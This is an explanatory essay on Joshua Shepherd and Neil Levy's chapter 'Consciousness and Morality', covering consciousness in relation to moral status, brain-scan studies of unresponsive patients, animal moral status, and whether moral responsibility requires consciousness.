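# Joshua Shepherd and Neil Levy on Consciousness and Morality

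## The chapter and the kinds of consciousness it distinguishes

*Consciousness and Morality* (2020) is a nineteen-page survey chapter by the philosophers Joshua Shepherd and Neil Levy on what consciousness has to do with ethics. It is chapter 30 of *The Oxford Handbook of the Philosophy of Consciousness*, which Uriah Kriegel edited for Oxford University Press. Shepherd and Levy discuss how consciousness may bear on moral status (whether others owe a being anything for its own sake), moral responsibility (including the control people have over what they do), and moral knowledge (how people come to know that an act is right or wrong).

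Their guiding question is whether a single feature of consciousness links all three areas. They grant that a reader might well expect that none does, because philosophers use "consciousness" for several different things and a different one could be involved in each area. They leave the question open until their conclusion, where they propose experiences of good and bad as a candidate.

Shepherd and Levy were both then at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Shepherd, now an ICREA Research Professor at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, had argued in *Moral Conflict in the Minimally Conscious State* (2016) that a life can go well or badly for someone only if there is something it is like to live it. His book *Consciousness and Moral Status* (2018) gives a systematic account of the value within experience. Levy had argued with the ethicist Julian Savulescu, in *Moral significance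 of phenomenal consciousness* (2009), that the full moral status of an ordinary adult rests on what information a mind can use rather than on how things feel to it. His book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) argues that direct responsibility for an act requires consciousness of the facts that give it its moral significance. The two could not agree on moral status, and they write that they are "of two minds".

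### Four kinds of consciousness

A being has phenomenal consciousness when there is something it is like to be in its mental states. Access consciousness, which comes from the philosopher Ned Block, is the availability of information to a being's systems for thinking, planning and controlling action. Block's definition does not include how anything feels. Self-consciousness is the capacity to think of oneself as oneself, and of one's features as one's own. Creature consciousness, which Shepherd and Levy take from David Rosenthal, is being awake rather than asleep or knocked out.

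A man lying awake with a toothache has creature consciousness because he is awake, and phenomenal consciousness because he feels the throbbing. He also has access consciousness, because he knows which tooth hurts and can use that knowledge to chew on the other side or decide to ring the dentist. He is self-conscious when he thinks of himself as the sort of person who always puts off the dentist. If he falls asleep and dreams that the tooth still hurts, he loses creature consciousness but is still phenomenally conscious, since there is still something it is like to be him. A teething baby feels pain and has some ability to act on it, but presumably has no thoughts about what sort of person it is.

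Phenomenal and access consciousness are harder to separate, because they occur together in ordinary waking life. Levy and Savulescu describe how one might occur without the other. Block has argued that people sometimes experience more than they can use at that moment. Conversely, someone in the middle of a well-practised routine may be using information about the surroundings without feeling anything in particular about it. It is also possible that sufficiently rich access brings phenomenal consciousness with it, though Levy and Savulescu note that nobody has shown this.

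Shepherd and Levy say that the four-way division is only a start. Phenomenal consciousness alone includes perception, thought, emotion, the experience of acting, and pleasure and pain. Someone who concludes that phenomenal consciousness matters morally still has to say whether all of it does.

### Patients who are awake but unresponsive

Shepherd and Levy define a being as having moral status when some property, or set of properties, makes it deserve certain kinds of treatment or gives it a right to them. Which kinds depends on the being and on one's moral theory, but moral status at least gives others reasons not to harm or kill the being or frustrate its interests. These reasons are prima facie, meaning that they can be outweighed. Because the definition does not mention consciousness, Shepherd and Levy need to argue that consciousness is relevant to moral status, and they begin with a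 medical case.

After a brain injury, a stroke or certain diseases, some patients fall into a coma and then wake from it without becoming responsive. They sleep and wake in cycles and their senses are unimpaired, but they do not react to their own name or to anything in front of them. Doctors call this the persistent vegetative state or, more recently, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. With tube feeding, it can last for decades. If a patient responds inconsistently, for instance by sometimes following an object with the eyes, doctors instead diagnose a minimally conscious state.

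When families of vegetative patients have asked courts to allow feeding to end, courts have sometimes ordered it. Shepherd and Levy take these rulings to indicate that judges often think such patients have a greatly reduced interest in continuing to live. Since the patients are awake, creature consciousness cannot be what the judges think they lack.

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a woman with this diagnosis. While a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner tracked activity across her brain, they asked her to imagine playing tennis in some trials and walking from room to room in her house in others, for thirty seconds at a time. Levy and Savulescu recount that the tennis instruction produced activity in the supplementary motor area, while the house instruction produced activity in different regions, including the parahippocampal gyrus. Healthy volunteers given the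 same instructions showed the same patterns.

The design let Owen's team avoid the much-disputed question of which brain processes make a state conscious. They only needed to show that the woman was doing something on request. They could then infer that she was conscious, as people ordinarily do when someone understands a request and carries it out.

Four years later, Monti and colleagues, including Owen, tested 54 patients at centres in Cambridge and Liège for *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010). One apparently vegetative patient answered yes-or-no questions by imagining tennis for one answer and moving through a familiar place for the other.

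Shepherd and Levy supposed that the proportion of unresponsive patients with such hidden abilities was "almost certainly very small", but later evidence has superseded that guess. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024), Bodien, Allanson and colleagues pooled data on 353 adults, collected at six centres between 2006 and 2023. Patients with cognitive motor dissociation do not respond to commands at the bedside, but their brain activity shows a response. Staff scored each patient's behaviour on a standard scale. Within seven days of that examination, the patient also received commands (the tennis instruction, or "imagine opening and closing your hand") during fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, or both.

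Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) responded in the recordings. Many of the 241 had some other sign of awareness. Of the 140 diagnosed with coma or vegetative state, who are closest to Owen's patient, 28 (20 per cent) responded in the recordings. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 paper on suffering in such patients, gives "up to 1 in 4" for the vegetative diagnosis, but in Bodien's data that is the rate for all 241.

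These figures are not population rates, because the patients were a convenience sample, the long-term cases had all survived their injuries and reached a research hospital, and the rate varied from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another. The method also missed most of the patients who followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside. Only 43 of those 112 patients (38 per cent) produced a detectable response in the recordings, so a negative result proves very little.

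The fMRI and EEG results barely agreed with each other, which is a bigger problem for treating the recordings as a test of consciousness. The kappa coefficient, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.02 and 0.04. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may fluctuate between sessions, or that the two techniques may measure somewhat different things. If the techniques do measure different things, they may not both measure consciousness.

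### From brain activity to moral status

Shepherd and Levy are interested in how people reacted to the studies of 2006 and 2010. They say that very many people took the evidence of consciousness as evidence that these patients have a higher moral status than anyone had thought. They give no survey data for this observation, and they do not assume that the reaction was justified. If it was, the moral status of animals, and perhaps of artificial intelligences, might also depend on whether they are conscious.

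On a rival reading, vegetative patients may have a weak interest in living because they can no longer engage in worthwhile activities, and the absence of consciousness is irrelevant. Shepherd and Levy connect this thought with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Franklin Miller, who argued in 2013 that killing is wrong because it takes away all of a person's abilities. Shepherd and Levy reply that the excitement over the brain scans counts against this reading, because people thought something of great moral importance had been discovered even though the patients were as immobile as before.

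This answer is weaker than it looks, because imagining tennis on request is itself an ability, and a patient who can answer questions might have a say in her own care. Shepherd had noticed in 2016 that one could extend Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller's view in this way, by tying a patient's moral significance to her remaining mental abilities. Some of the excitement may also have been hope that the patients would get better, since Bodien and colleagues cite earlier work that associates hidden responses with faster recovery and a better outcome a year after the injury. The public reaction is consistent with these explanations as well as with the idea that consciousness matters for its own sake.

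Levy worries instead that the patients may not have been conscious at all, a doubt he came to gradually. In 2009 he and Savulescu thought that the evidence favoured consciousness in Owen's patient, on balance but not conclusively. Critics had suggested that the instructions might have triggered her brain activity automatically. Owen's team replied that such automatic effects fade within seconds, whereas her activity lasted for the full thirty. Levy and Savulescu found this reply insufficient. They cited an experiment in which psychologists exposed volunteers to stimuli associated with high performance, interrupted them during a word puzzle and made them wait five minutes. These volunteers were more likely than others to return to the puzzle when they could have done a more enjoyable task, so a goal they had not consciously adopted had lasted through the break. Levy and Savulescu admitted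 that the comparison was loose, since the volunteers were fully conscious.

Levy's later and stronger doubt appears in a footnote to the chapter, which cites Davies and Levy (2016), *Persistent Vegetative State, Akinetic Mutism, and Consciousness*. Levy set out the reasoning in a blog post, *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*. Owen's inference assumes that following an instruction requires agency and that agency requires consciousness. Levy disputes the first assumption with a comparison he takes from the philosopher Colin Klein. People with akinetic mutism cannot form intentions of their own accord, but with the right prompt they will follow instructions and answer questions, and some can read a passage and answer questions about it. The responsive vegetative patients have damage to much the same parts of the brain, so they too may respond only because someone has prompted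 them. Levy thinks that behaviour so dependent on a stimulus is too inflexible to count as agency.

In *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State* (2017), Klein concludes that the responsive patients probably are conscious, partly because people with milder akinetic mutism report a strangely empty kind of awareness. Levy replies that prompts may elicit those reports just as they elicit everything else these people do.

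A reader from Western University, where Owen works, pointed out beneath the post that Levy's doubt also applies to the bedside scales doctors use every day, which rest on the same inference from following commands to being conscious. Levy accepted this, and said he was also sceptical about some of the responses that lead to a diagnosis of minimal consciousness. The comparison with akinetic mutism also seems unlikely to cover all 60 of Bodien's patients, whose injuries included head trauma, stroke and cardiac arrest. Still, Bodien and colleagues counted brain responses to commands. Their figures make hidden responses look much less unusual than they did in 2006, but don't answer Levy's question about what those responses prove.

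If he is wrong and the patients are conscious, one still has to ask in which sense. A patient who answers questions has information available for use, which is fairly direct evidence of access consciousness. Inferring phenomenal consciousness takes a further step. Shepherd wrote in 2016 that, for all anyone knows, a minimally conscious patient could have access consciousness although there is nothing it is like to be that patient. He added that if the philosopher Tim Bayne is right to treat signs of agency as markers of phenomenal consciousness, much of the evidence for access consciousness will also be evidence for phenomenal consciousness. Levy and Savulescu saw no way to test for self-consciousness without asking patients about their hopes and fears for the future, which requires much more than a code for yes and no.

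These differences matter for patient care. Pain relief makes sense only for a patient who can feel pain, which requires phenomenal consciousness. Whether to continue feeding a patient depends on whether the patient has a serious interest in continuing to live, and Shepherd and Levy disagree about which kind of consciousness that interest requires.

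## Which kind of consciousness gives a being moral status

Many people seem to assume that a being matters morally because it has phenomenal consciousness, although Shepherd and Levy remark that few have examined this assumption systematically. They state it using four linked claims that the philosopher Jeff Sebo set out in 2015. If a being is sentient, it has interests, by which Sebo means its present motivations. If it has interests, others can harm it by frustrating them. If others can harm it, they have a prima facie duty not to. If they have that duty, the being has a prima facie right not to be harmed by them.

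Shepherd and Levy find two gaps in Sebo's chain, asking why only a sentient being could have motivations and why having motivations should be enough for a being to be harmed and to have rights. A cleaning robot that heads for its charger when the battery runs low has something like a goal. If that counts as a motivation, the rest of the chain implies that the robot has a right not to be harmed, although nobody supposes that it feels anything. If it doesn't count because the robot feels nothing, then feeling must contribute something that is missing from the chain.

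Shepherd and Levy suggest that consciousness contributes value, since some experiences seem to be good or bad in themselves.

1. Suffering cannot differ in badness unless the sufferer's total experience differs too.
2. The best explanation of this is that suffering is bad because of what it is like.
3. So at least some experiences are good or bad in themselves, whatever attitude anyone happens to take to them.
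4. A being that can have such experiences bears this value.
5. A being that bears value merits treatment that respects it.
6. So a being that can have such experiences has moral status.

### Testing the steps

The claims about suffering come from the philosopher Guy Kahane, who takes suffering to be pain together with a felt dislike of it. He holds that suffering is objectively bad, so anyone has a reason to end it, whether it is their own or someone else's. In defending this view, he considers what he calls hedonic inversion, in which someone has exactly the same total experience as a person in excruciating pain, yet the experience is not bad, or is even intensely enjoyable. Kahane thinks we cannot make sense of this.

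Kahane's claim is consistent with some people enjoying pain. In *Consciousness and Moral Status*, Shepherd discusses Colin Klein's account of people who keep pushing at a loose tooth or eat very hot chillies. Klein thinks they enjoy the painfulness itself, because it is right at the edge of what they can bear. The enjoyment and the sense of being near a limit are part of what the experience is like for them, so their total experience differs from that of someone who merely hurts.

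It is harder to get from there to the claim that suffering is bad because of how it feels. Two things can always go together without one explaining the other. For example, a triangle has three equal sides whenever it has three equal angles, but it would be odd to say that the angles make the sides equal. Kahane accepts this point and argues only that the feel of suffering is the best available explanation of why it is bad.

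However, Kahane's own definition of suffering is also compatible with a rival view, that pain is bad only because the sufferer dislikes it. Suffering, as he defines it, includes dislike, so holding the total experience fixed also holds the dislike fixed. A philosopher who takes the rival view can therefore agree that hedonic inversion is impossible. Shepherd and Levy leave open whether the dislike is a conscious desire, an emotion or something else. If it is a desire for the pain to stop, suffering might be bad because that desire is frustrated. They conclude only that a view like Kahane's is "at least defensible", which seems about right.

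Shepherd and Levy give less attention to the step from value to how others should treat a being. They call this step plausible and say it would require others, prima facie, not to frustrate a being's attempts to reach pleasant states or push it out of them. But people often think a painting has value in itself without thinking they owe it anything.

In his book, Shepherd closes this gap by defining moral status so that a being has it if and only if it has non-derivative value, meaning value that does not come from its connection with some other valuable thing. How one should treat the being depends largely on the way it has that value. Shepherd leaves open whether works of art and rivers have moral status too. His definition makes the step secure, but it also makes "moral status" a less specific notion, since a dog and a painting might both have it. The important question is then what is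 distinctive about the value in a dog's life, and answering it requires a theory of valuable experience.

### Shepherd's theory of valuable experience

In the chapter, Shepherd and Levy do not say which kind of consciousness gives a being moral status. Their argument relies on Kahane's view, which covers only suffering, and their discussion of moral status does not cite Shepherd's book, which had appeared two years earlier.

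Shepherd proposes that an experience has value, positive or negative, if and only if it is evaluative and affect is essential to it. An affective experience is one that feels good or bad, and he includes emotions as well as pleasure and pain. He rejects the idea that experience is valuable simply because there is something it is like to have it, since that is equally true of good and bad experiences and so can't explain the difference between them.

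Shepherd supports this with two invented cases. Koharu, an expert wine taster, is suffering from flat affect. She can still tell that a wine is excellent, but she gets no joy from it and says there is nothing good about the taste. Saanvi knows little about art, but she wanders into a room of Rothko paintings and starts weeping. He concludes that Saanvi's experience is highly valuable and that Koharu's has no value, although Koharu is the one making accurate evaluations.

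The cases make it plausible that an experience without affect is not good as an experience. Shepherd also wants to show that nothing else in a mental life has non-derivative value, and here he relies on what he calls presence. The contents of an experience are present to the subject's mind because of what it is like to have the experience, and he can find nothing outside consciousness that makes them present in this way. He borrows an example from the philosopher Connie Rosati, in which a woman sleeps through her whole life in a world full of beauty. None of that beauty seems to be a good in her life, and Shepherd thinks this would still be so if she woke up and felt nothing about it.

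The example of the sleeping woman does not show that phenomenal consciousness in particular is what matters, because she also lacks access consciousness of her surroundings, since she cannot think about the beauty or respond to it. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain’t All That*, makes a similar point against the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who argues that consciousness connects a person to her achievements by bringing them into her experience. Levy asks why access consciousness could not make that connection. Shepherd would have to say that information can be available to someone without being present to her, which the example of the sleeping woman does not show.

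Other parts of the theory concern how much value an experience has. G. E. Moore held that an emotion has little value on its own and gains value mainly by being directed at something worthy. Shepherd replies with the example of a traveller who wrongly believes their child has died and grieves for days before getting home and learning the truth. Those days are among the worst of the parent's life, even though nothing has happened to the child.

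Shepherd thinks the value of an experience depends on more than how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Most experiences are what he calls "thick", meaning that they combine felt evaluation with other properties, such as sounds, memories and thoughts, in a unified whole. He argues that the value of a thick experience depends on everything that makes it the experience it is. If a neurological disorder gave someone the bad feelings of grief with no awareness of having lost anyone, that would be bad, but much less bad than grieving for a person they loved.

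Suppose a composer and a small child both hear a Debussy étude and find it pleasant. Both experience the music and have an affective response to it, so on Shepherd's theory both experiences have value. But the composer may also notice an unexpected harmony, remember what came before it and enjoy how the two fit together. Her pleasure is then part of a richer experience, so Shepherd concludes that she has the potential for more valuable experiences of the étude than the child has.

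Shepherd then imagines the composer and the child at play. The composer enjoys a game of squash, but the child is completely absorbed in a game of tag, and Shepherd guesses that her experience is at least as valuable and probably much better. He describes the difference using the idea of an evaluative space, roughly the range of felt evaluations a being is capable of. The space is larger if the being has more capacities for such evaluation, or more subtle ones. It is more coherent if memory, reasoning and knowledge connect one experience with another. The composer has more subtle capacities for music, but the child may have greater capacities for play. Because the space has several dimensions, Shepherd thinks direct comparisons between very different minds "will rarely be appropriate".

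### Plans, selves and an interest in living

According to the chapter, Levy thinks phenomenal consciousness can give a being an interest in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, but cannot give it an interest in having a life. He thinks a being needs an interest in having a life for the moral status that adult humans typically have and many animals lack.

Levy's argument, which goes back to his 2009 paper with Savulescu, starts from the fact that people care how their lives go. They have plans and desires about the future, and they think of themselves as lasting into it. All of this requires rational thought and deliberation, and therefore access consciousness. In support of this view, Shepherd and Levy add that the states people care about are largely informational. Even satisfaction at getting what one wanted might consist of information rather than feeling.

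In his later paper, Levy discusses Bradford's example of a prisoner who wants his children to flourish but cannot find out whether they do. Bradford says that the prisoner would be much better off if he were experientially aware that they were flourishing. Levy agrees that he would be better off, but points out that he lacks news of his children. The example compares having information with not having it, so it does not show that the feeling that comes with the news, rather than the news itself, improves his life.

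Levy's view explains well why hurting a being differs from killing it painlessly. A creature that lives from moment to moment has an obvious interest in avoiding pain, but it is less clear what interest it has in being alive next year. Access consciousness alone does not give a being a serious interest in living, though. A mouse that remembers where the food is and goes there presumably has some access consciousness but no plans for its life. The serious interest comes from planning and caring, which require access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness may be required too, if plans matter only to someone who can feel how they turn out. To rule this out, Levy needs the further claim that informational states can do nearly everything people attribute to feelings, and Shepherd rejects that claim.

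Shepherd gives an example that bears on Levy's argument, though its target is a related view held by Jeff McMahan. McMahan holds that death harms a being less if its mind has weaker connections to its own future. Shepherd imagines a woman whose brain rewires itself so fast that every ten to twelve months she loses her skills, interests and languages and acquires new ones. The rewiring overwrites her memories and can even change her personality. Shepherd says it would be as wrong to kill her as to kill anyone else. McMahan's view has trouble explaining this. Levy can explain it more easily, because at any given time the woman has plans and cares about her life, even if she will soon forget those plans.

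Peter Singer emphasizes self-consciousness instead. He writes that beings that are conscious but not self-conscious come closer to being "receptacles for experiences of pleasure and pain", because they have no desires about their own future existence. If full moral status depends on self-consciousness, many animals lack that status, and perhaps minimally conscious patients do too.

The chapter briefly reports Shepherd's reply that self-consciousness does not matter much on its own, but only as one of a group of capacities that together make a mind sophisticated. These include control of thought and attention and the coordination of perception, imagination and memory. Levy says that a machine might count as self-conscious merely because it labels some information as about itself and processes it accordingly. This supports Shepherd, because it is hard to believe that adding such a label would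 turn a receptacle into something with a serious claim to life.

But the reply also brings Shepherd's view closer to Levy's, since one can describe attention, memory and control without mentioning how anything feels. In his book, Shepherd says these capacities matter because they can amplify the value of a being's experiences, whereas Levy thinks they can matter directly.

### Mice and mantis shrimps

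Levy argues in a 2024 paper that phenomenal consciousness cannot explain differences in moral status between species. He thinks that factory farming is morally unacceptable and that human convenience does not outweigh animal suffering. He also thinks that, other things being equal, if we have to choose between a human's life and that of most other animals, we may choose the human's and very plausibly must.

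On one view, phenomenal consciousness is a threshold, and any being that has it gets full protection. Levy attributes this kind of view to Charles Siewert, Diane O'Leary and Uriah Kriegel, who hold that conscious beings deserve a respect that forbids sacrificing one merely because others would gain more. Mice are almost certainly conscious, so on this view it would be wrong to set traps to protect a grain store, even if few mice would die and many more people depended on the grain.

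If moral status instead rises with the richness of experience, humans may not have the highest status. A mantis shrimp has between 12 and 16 kinds of light-sensitive cell for seeing colour, while humans have three, and some mantis shrimps can tune their colour vision to their surroundings. Bats echolocate, and bees detect the Earth's magnetic field. Levy argues that nobody knows whether these animals have richer experiences than people do, and that it would be strange if the priority of human life depended on the answer. He reports that his own experiences, apart from pain, seem rather faint, and wonders what that would mean for his own moral status.

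Levy also considers whether Shepherd's theory could help. He argues that having several dimensions of value does not by itself make minds impossible to compare, and that the dimensions may not balance out. Someone who already finds music richer may be keener to study it, and so pull further ahead. If Shepherd is right that comparisons between minds are rarely appropriate, Shepherd can no longer say that humans matter more than mice. Levy prefers to let cognitive complexity count in its own right, so that his own could more than make up for what he lacks compared with a shrimp.

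Shepherd has since become more sympathetic to the idea that a being could matter without phenomenal consciousness, but his best reply is that counting a mantis shrimp's kinds of light-sensitive cell measures how finely it might tell colours apart. On his theory, that ability has no value unless the animal also feels something about what it sees. In *The moral status of conscious subjects*, Shepherd takes up Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that perception and felt evaluation may have evolved separately. Spiders may perceive a great deal but have few motivating feelings, while gastropods, such as snails and slugs, may perceive little but have many. Shepherd says his framework would then favour protecting gastropods before spiders. The mantis shrimp could turn out to be like the spider, with rich perception but few motivating feelings.

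In the same chapter, Shepherd says richness also involves complexity and coherence, not only variety. Complexity is how much a being can bring together in a single experience, and coherence is the way experiences make sense together over time. Humans plausibly do well on both, but some animals may not. Shepherd cites research in which rabbits were bad at applying what they had learned with one eye when they saw the same thing with the other.

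Levy is right that minds can be compared even when they differ on many dimensions, and Shepherd should concede this. Shepherd needs such comparisons anyway, because he says that someone who must choose which of two beings to kill should, other things being equal, consider how sophisticated their evaluative lives are. He could say that one mind ranks above another only when it is ahead on all or nearly all the dimensions that matter. Then neither the composer nor the child would rank above the other, but a human might rank above a mouse.

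Shepherd would not take it as a refutation if the mouse did turn out to be our equal. He objects to theories that start from the judgement that humans have the highest status and then look for something to justify it. He would rather work out what is valuable in a mental life and see who has it, and he says it is not obvious that humans outrank many other animals. Levy adds in a footnote that he takes no stand on whether we should want to keep the claim that humans matter more. Shepherd is drawn to the view that all but the simplest conscious lives have "incalculable worth". He admits that this view would require radical changes in how people treat animals, but he does not explain what, for example, a farmer with mice in the grain store should do.

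Levy's worry about ranking people also applies to his own view. The ability to plan and reason varies between people, and education can widen the gap, as it can with music. Shepherd may have the better account, because he does not tie the value of a life closely to intelligence. He cites a survey in which children with Down's syndrome scored lower than other children on motor skills and cognitive development but the same on positive and negative emotions. On Shepherd's theory, the emotional scores are better evidence of how valuable the children's experiences are. Levy would have to explain why their lower cognitive scores do not reduce their moral status.

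## Whether moral responsibility requires consciousness

Levy thinks moral responsibility, like moral status, depends mainly on information rather than feeling. Here, someone is morally responsible for an act if she deserves praise or blame for it. Shepherd and Levy observe that many philosophers have simply assumed that responsibility requires consciousness, and the assumption fits everyday excuses. For example, a host who puts salt in a guest's tea, thinking it is sugar, escapes most of the blame once the guest learns about the mistake. In *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, Hatcher (2022) describes a survey by Shepherd about a person who punches someone standing in the blind half of the puncher's visual field. Respondents were less likely to blame this puncher than one in a normal case.

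Some readers of neuroscience accept that moral responsibility requires consciousness. They think consciousness comes too late to affect what people do, so they conclude that nobody is ever responsible. Some moral philosophers reject the requirement because they think people can deserve praise or blame for an act without being conscious of its moral importance.

### Brain activity before a decision

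In Benjamin Libet's experiment, volunteers watched a dot circling an oscilloscope screen and noted where it was when they felt the urge to move their hand. Libet also recorded their brains' electrical activity. The readiness potential, a build-up of activity that precedes voluntary movement, began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many people took this to mean that the conscious intention plays no part in starting the movement.

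Soon and colleagues reported a much longer gap in 2008. Their volunteers chose which of two buttons to press, and patterns of activity in the parietal and prefrontal cortex predicted the choice an average of seven seconds ahead. The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Soon's team concluded that the experience of freedom is "no more than an illusion".

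Shepherd and Levy reply that Libet's result concerns, at best, the intention that immediately sets off a movement. Responsible action typically takes much longer than 350 milliseconds, even when someone rushes to push a child out of the way of a car, and many acts follow conscious deliberation. If a woman spends a week deciding whether to report a colleague's fraud, it hardly matters whether her brain starts preparing to pick up the phone a third of a second before she notices the urge.

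A gap of seven seconds would be more serious, because a decision fixed that early could not take account of anything the person learned afterwards. Shepherd and Levy point out that driving would be impossible if nobody could respond to reasons that arose in the last seven seconds. Yet drivers brake when a child steps into the road. They conclude that Soon's team probably detected an inclination, which the volunteers could still have overridden, and an accuracy of 60 per cent fits that reading well. Experienced drivers do a good deal automatically, so the driving example does not show that they respond consciously, and Levy still has to explain what consciousness contributes.

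Later research also casts doubt on whether the readiness potential is a decision. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that it largely reflects random fluctuations in brain activity. On this account, when people have no reason to move at a particular moment, they move when the activity happens to cross a threshold. Researchers find the readiness potential by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. Since every recording ends with a crossing, the average rises towards the movement even if the decision occurs only near the end. The early activity Libet recorded would then make a movement more likely without committing the person to it.

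### Huck Finn, a forgotten birthday and a sleepwalker

Shepherd and Levy find the examples from moral philosophy more persuasive. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn helps Jim, who is escaping from slavery, evade his pursuers, even though Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise. On her reading, he is not conscious that his act is right, or of the facts that make it right (at least not under an appropriate description). She suggests that if he deserves praise anyway, there are no other facts a person would plausibly need to be conscious of to deserve it.

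Angela Smith gives the example of a woman who forgets her friend's birthday and so doesn't ring her. The woman is not conscious that it is her friend's birthday, or that she ought to be doing anything. Smith thinks the woman is still directly to blame, not merely to blame for having failed to take precautions against forgetting.

Sleepwalkers seem to show that a person need not even be awake to act in complex ways. Early on 24 May 1987, a Canadian, Kenneth Parks, got up from his couch, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' home. He strangled his father-in-law into unconsciousness and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He and many of his relatives had a history of sleepwalking, and two sleep studies found abnormalities. The court acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal. In another case, a woman who had taken zolpidem for insomnia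 got out of bed, logged on to her computer and sent three emails in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks, and remembered nothing afterwards. Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland have used such behaviour to question the importance of consciousness. If a sleeping person can respond to the road well enough to drive, it is not obvious why responsibility should require anything more.

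### Levy's answer

Caruso's (2015) *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* sets out Levy's consciousness thesis, which holds that an agent is morally responsible for an act only if she is conscious of the facts, as she takes them to be, that make the act morally good or bad. A thief who believes he is robbing a poor widow may still be to blame even if she is rich and has thrown the bag away, because he is conscious of what he takes to be the facts.

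Levy counts an agent as conscious of information when it is "personally available" to her. This means that she can retrieve it easily, given ordinary cues and without special prompting, and that it is already influencing what she does or thinks. She can be morally responsible without being conscious of every mental state that affects her. If responsibility required that, Levy says, nobody would ever be responsible for anything.

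Levy believes that nobody is ever responsible, because he thinks luck undermines responsibility. He defends the consciousness thesis partly because he expects people to accept it more easily than his general scepticism, and hopes it will reduce unjust blame.

Levy's explanation of sleepwalking starts with learned routines he calls action scripts. Someone learning to change gear in a car has to attend to each movement. With practice, each movement triggers the next and the sequence runs without attention. Shepherd and Levy cite brain-imaging studies in which people used large areas of the cortex when learning a skill, but much smaller areas when performing it after practice. A sleepwalker can therefore use skills he learned consciously. But the scripts respond only to cues built into them by past learning. While sleepwalking, Parks could follow the layout of the streets, but his mother-in-law's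 pleas did not stop him.

On Levy's account, he lacked a global workspace. Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace theory of consciousness, and Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and others developed it into a theory about the brain. According to the theory, the mind contains many specialised systems, and information becomes conscious when the workspace makes it available to many of them at once. An agent can then compare what she is doing, and its likely consequences, with her values, plans and other beliefs, and can stop if she finds a conflict.

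Levy argues that the two most popular kinds of responsibility theory both require this check. One kind bases responsibility on control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that an agent controls an act if the mechanism that produces it is reasons-responsive, meaning that it can recognise reasons for and against the act and adjust to them. The mechanism must respond in an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones. Perhaps something would have turned Parks back, but Levy says that Parks's scripts did not respond to reasons regularly enough to give him control.

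Other philosophers base responsibility on quality of will, the regard or disregard for others that an act expresses. Parks did not know that he was stabbing an innocent person, so this fact could not interact with his beliefs and concerns. Levy concludes that the stabbing did not express Parks's attitude toward the victim.

### The verdicts

Few people will object to Levy's verdict on Parks. Shepherd and Levy add that a sleepwalker may be indirectly responsible for what he does because he consciously acquired the scripts. That seems too weak a basis for blame, since Parks did nothing wrong by learning to drive. It would be more plausible to blame someone who left her car keys beside the bed and took a drug that she knew made her drive in her sleep.

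The forgotten birthday is a harder case. According to Levy, the woman is not directly to blame, because she could not compare her omission with her values while she was unaware of it. She may be indirectly to blame if she knew she was bad with dates and decided not to write this one down. But people often forget things without making such a decision, and then nobody is to blame, even though an apology still seems appropriate. This verdict is more uncomfortable when more is at stake. Hatcher recounts George Sher's example of a mother called Alessandra, who goes to collect her children from school on a hot day. She spends several hours sorting out a dispute about their behaviour and forgets that the dog is in the locked car.

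Huck is awake, so whether he is responsible depends on what he must be conscious of. Shepherd and Levy say that agents in cases like Arpaly's are not responsible, which would mean that Huck deserves no direct credit for protecting Jim. That is hard to believe, and Levy may not have to accept it. Huck knows that Jim will lose his freedom if the pursuers catch him. This is plausibly one of the facts that make the act good, and Huck is conscious of it even though he draws the wrong conclusion about what he ought to do.

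Levy could reply that Huck does not recognise this fact as a moral reason to help. In Caruso's summary, Levy sometimes requires consciousness of the morally important facts and sometimes consciousness of their moral significance. The second requirement rules out praising Huck, but it would also excuse a slave-catcher who knew exactly what he was doing to Jim and sincerely thought it right. Levy would do better to require only consciousness of the facts and accept that Huck deserves praise.

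Unconscious prejudice raises a similar difficulty. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to compare a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated, and the experimenters varied which was which. People preferred the man either way, and they gave more weight to whichever qualification he had. Levy says they were conscious of the qualification but not of the bias that led them to favor it, so they could not test the bias against their values. He holds that if they would have changed their minds on noticing the bias, the decision was sexist but they were not directly to blame for its sexism.

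### Criticisms of the thesis

A reviewer in The Philosophers' Magazine objects that an unconscious attitude can often become conscious, and would if the person cared enough. A man who cared enough about equality might have discovered his bias and changed it. If he hasn't, that may show that his other attitudes are compatible with it. The reviewer suggests negligence might reflect on a person in the same way. This is plausible for someone who forgets her friend's birthday every year, but much less so for someone who forgets once. Alessandra may love her dog and still have forgotten it during a long and upsetting afternoon.

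Another objection concerns control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* discusses a case from Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas in which Randy promises to buy bourbon on his way to work. He starts thinking about a paper he is writing, drives past the shop and remembers only when he arrives. On a leading model of attention, the mind continually scores the things it could attend to by the value of attending to them. Learning keeps these scores roughly in line with the person's aims. Randy's scores should have changed as he approached the shop, but they did not. Still, the mechanism generally responds to reasons, which might be enough to make him responsible.

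Levy would answer that Randy could not respond to a fact he was unaware of. But Levy relies on Fischer and Ravizza, who ask whether the mechanism behind an act responds to reasons across a range of situations, not whether it did so on this occasion. By that standard, Randy may have had control over his forgetting. Levy would have to show that the mechanism is as rigid as a sleepwalker's scripts, or require more control than Fischer and Ravizza do.

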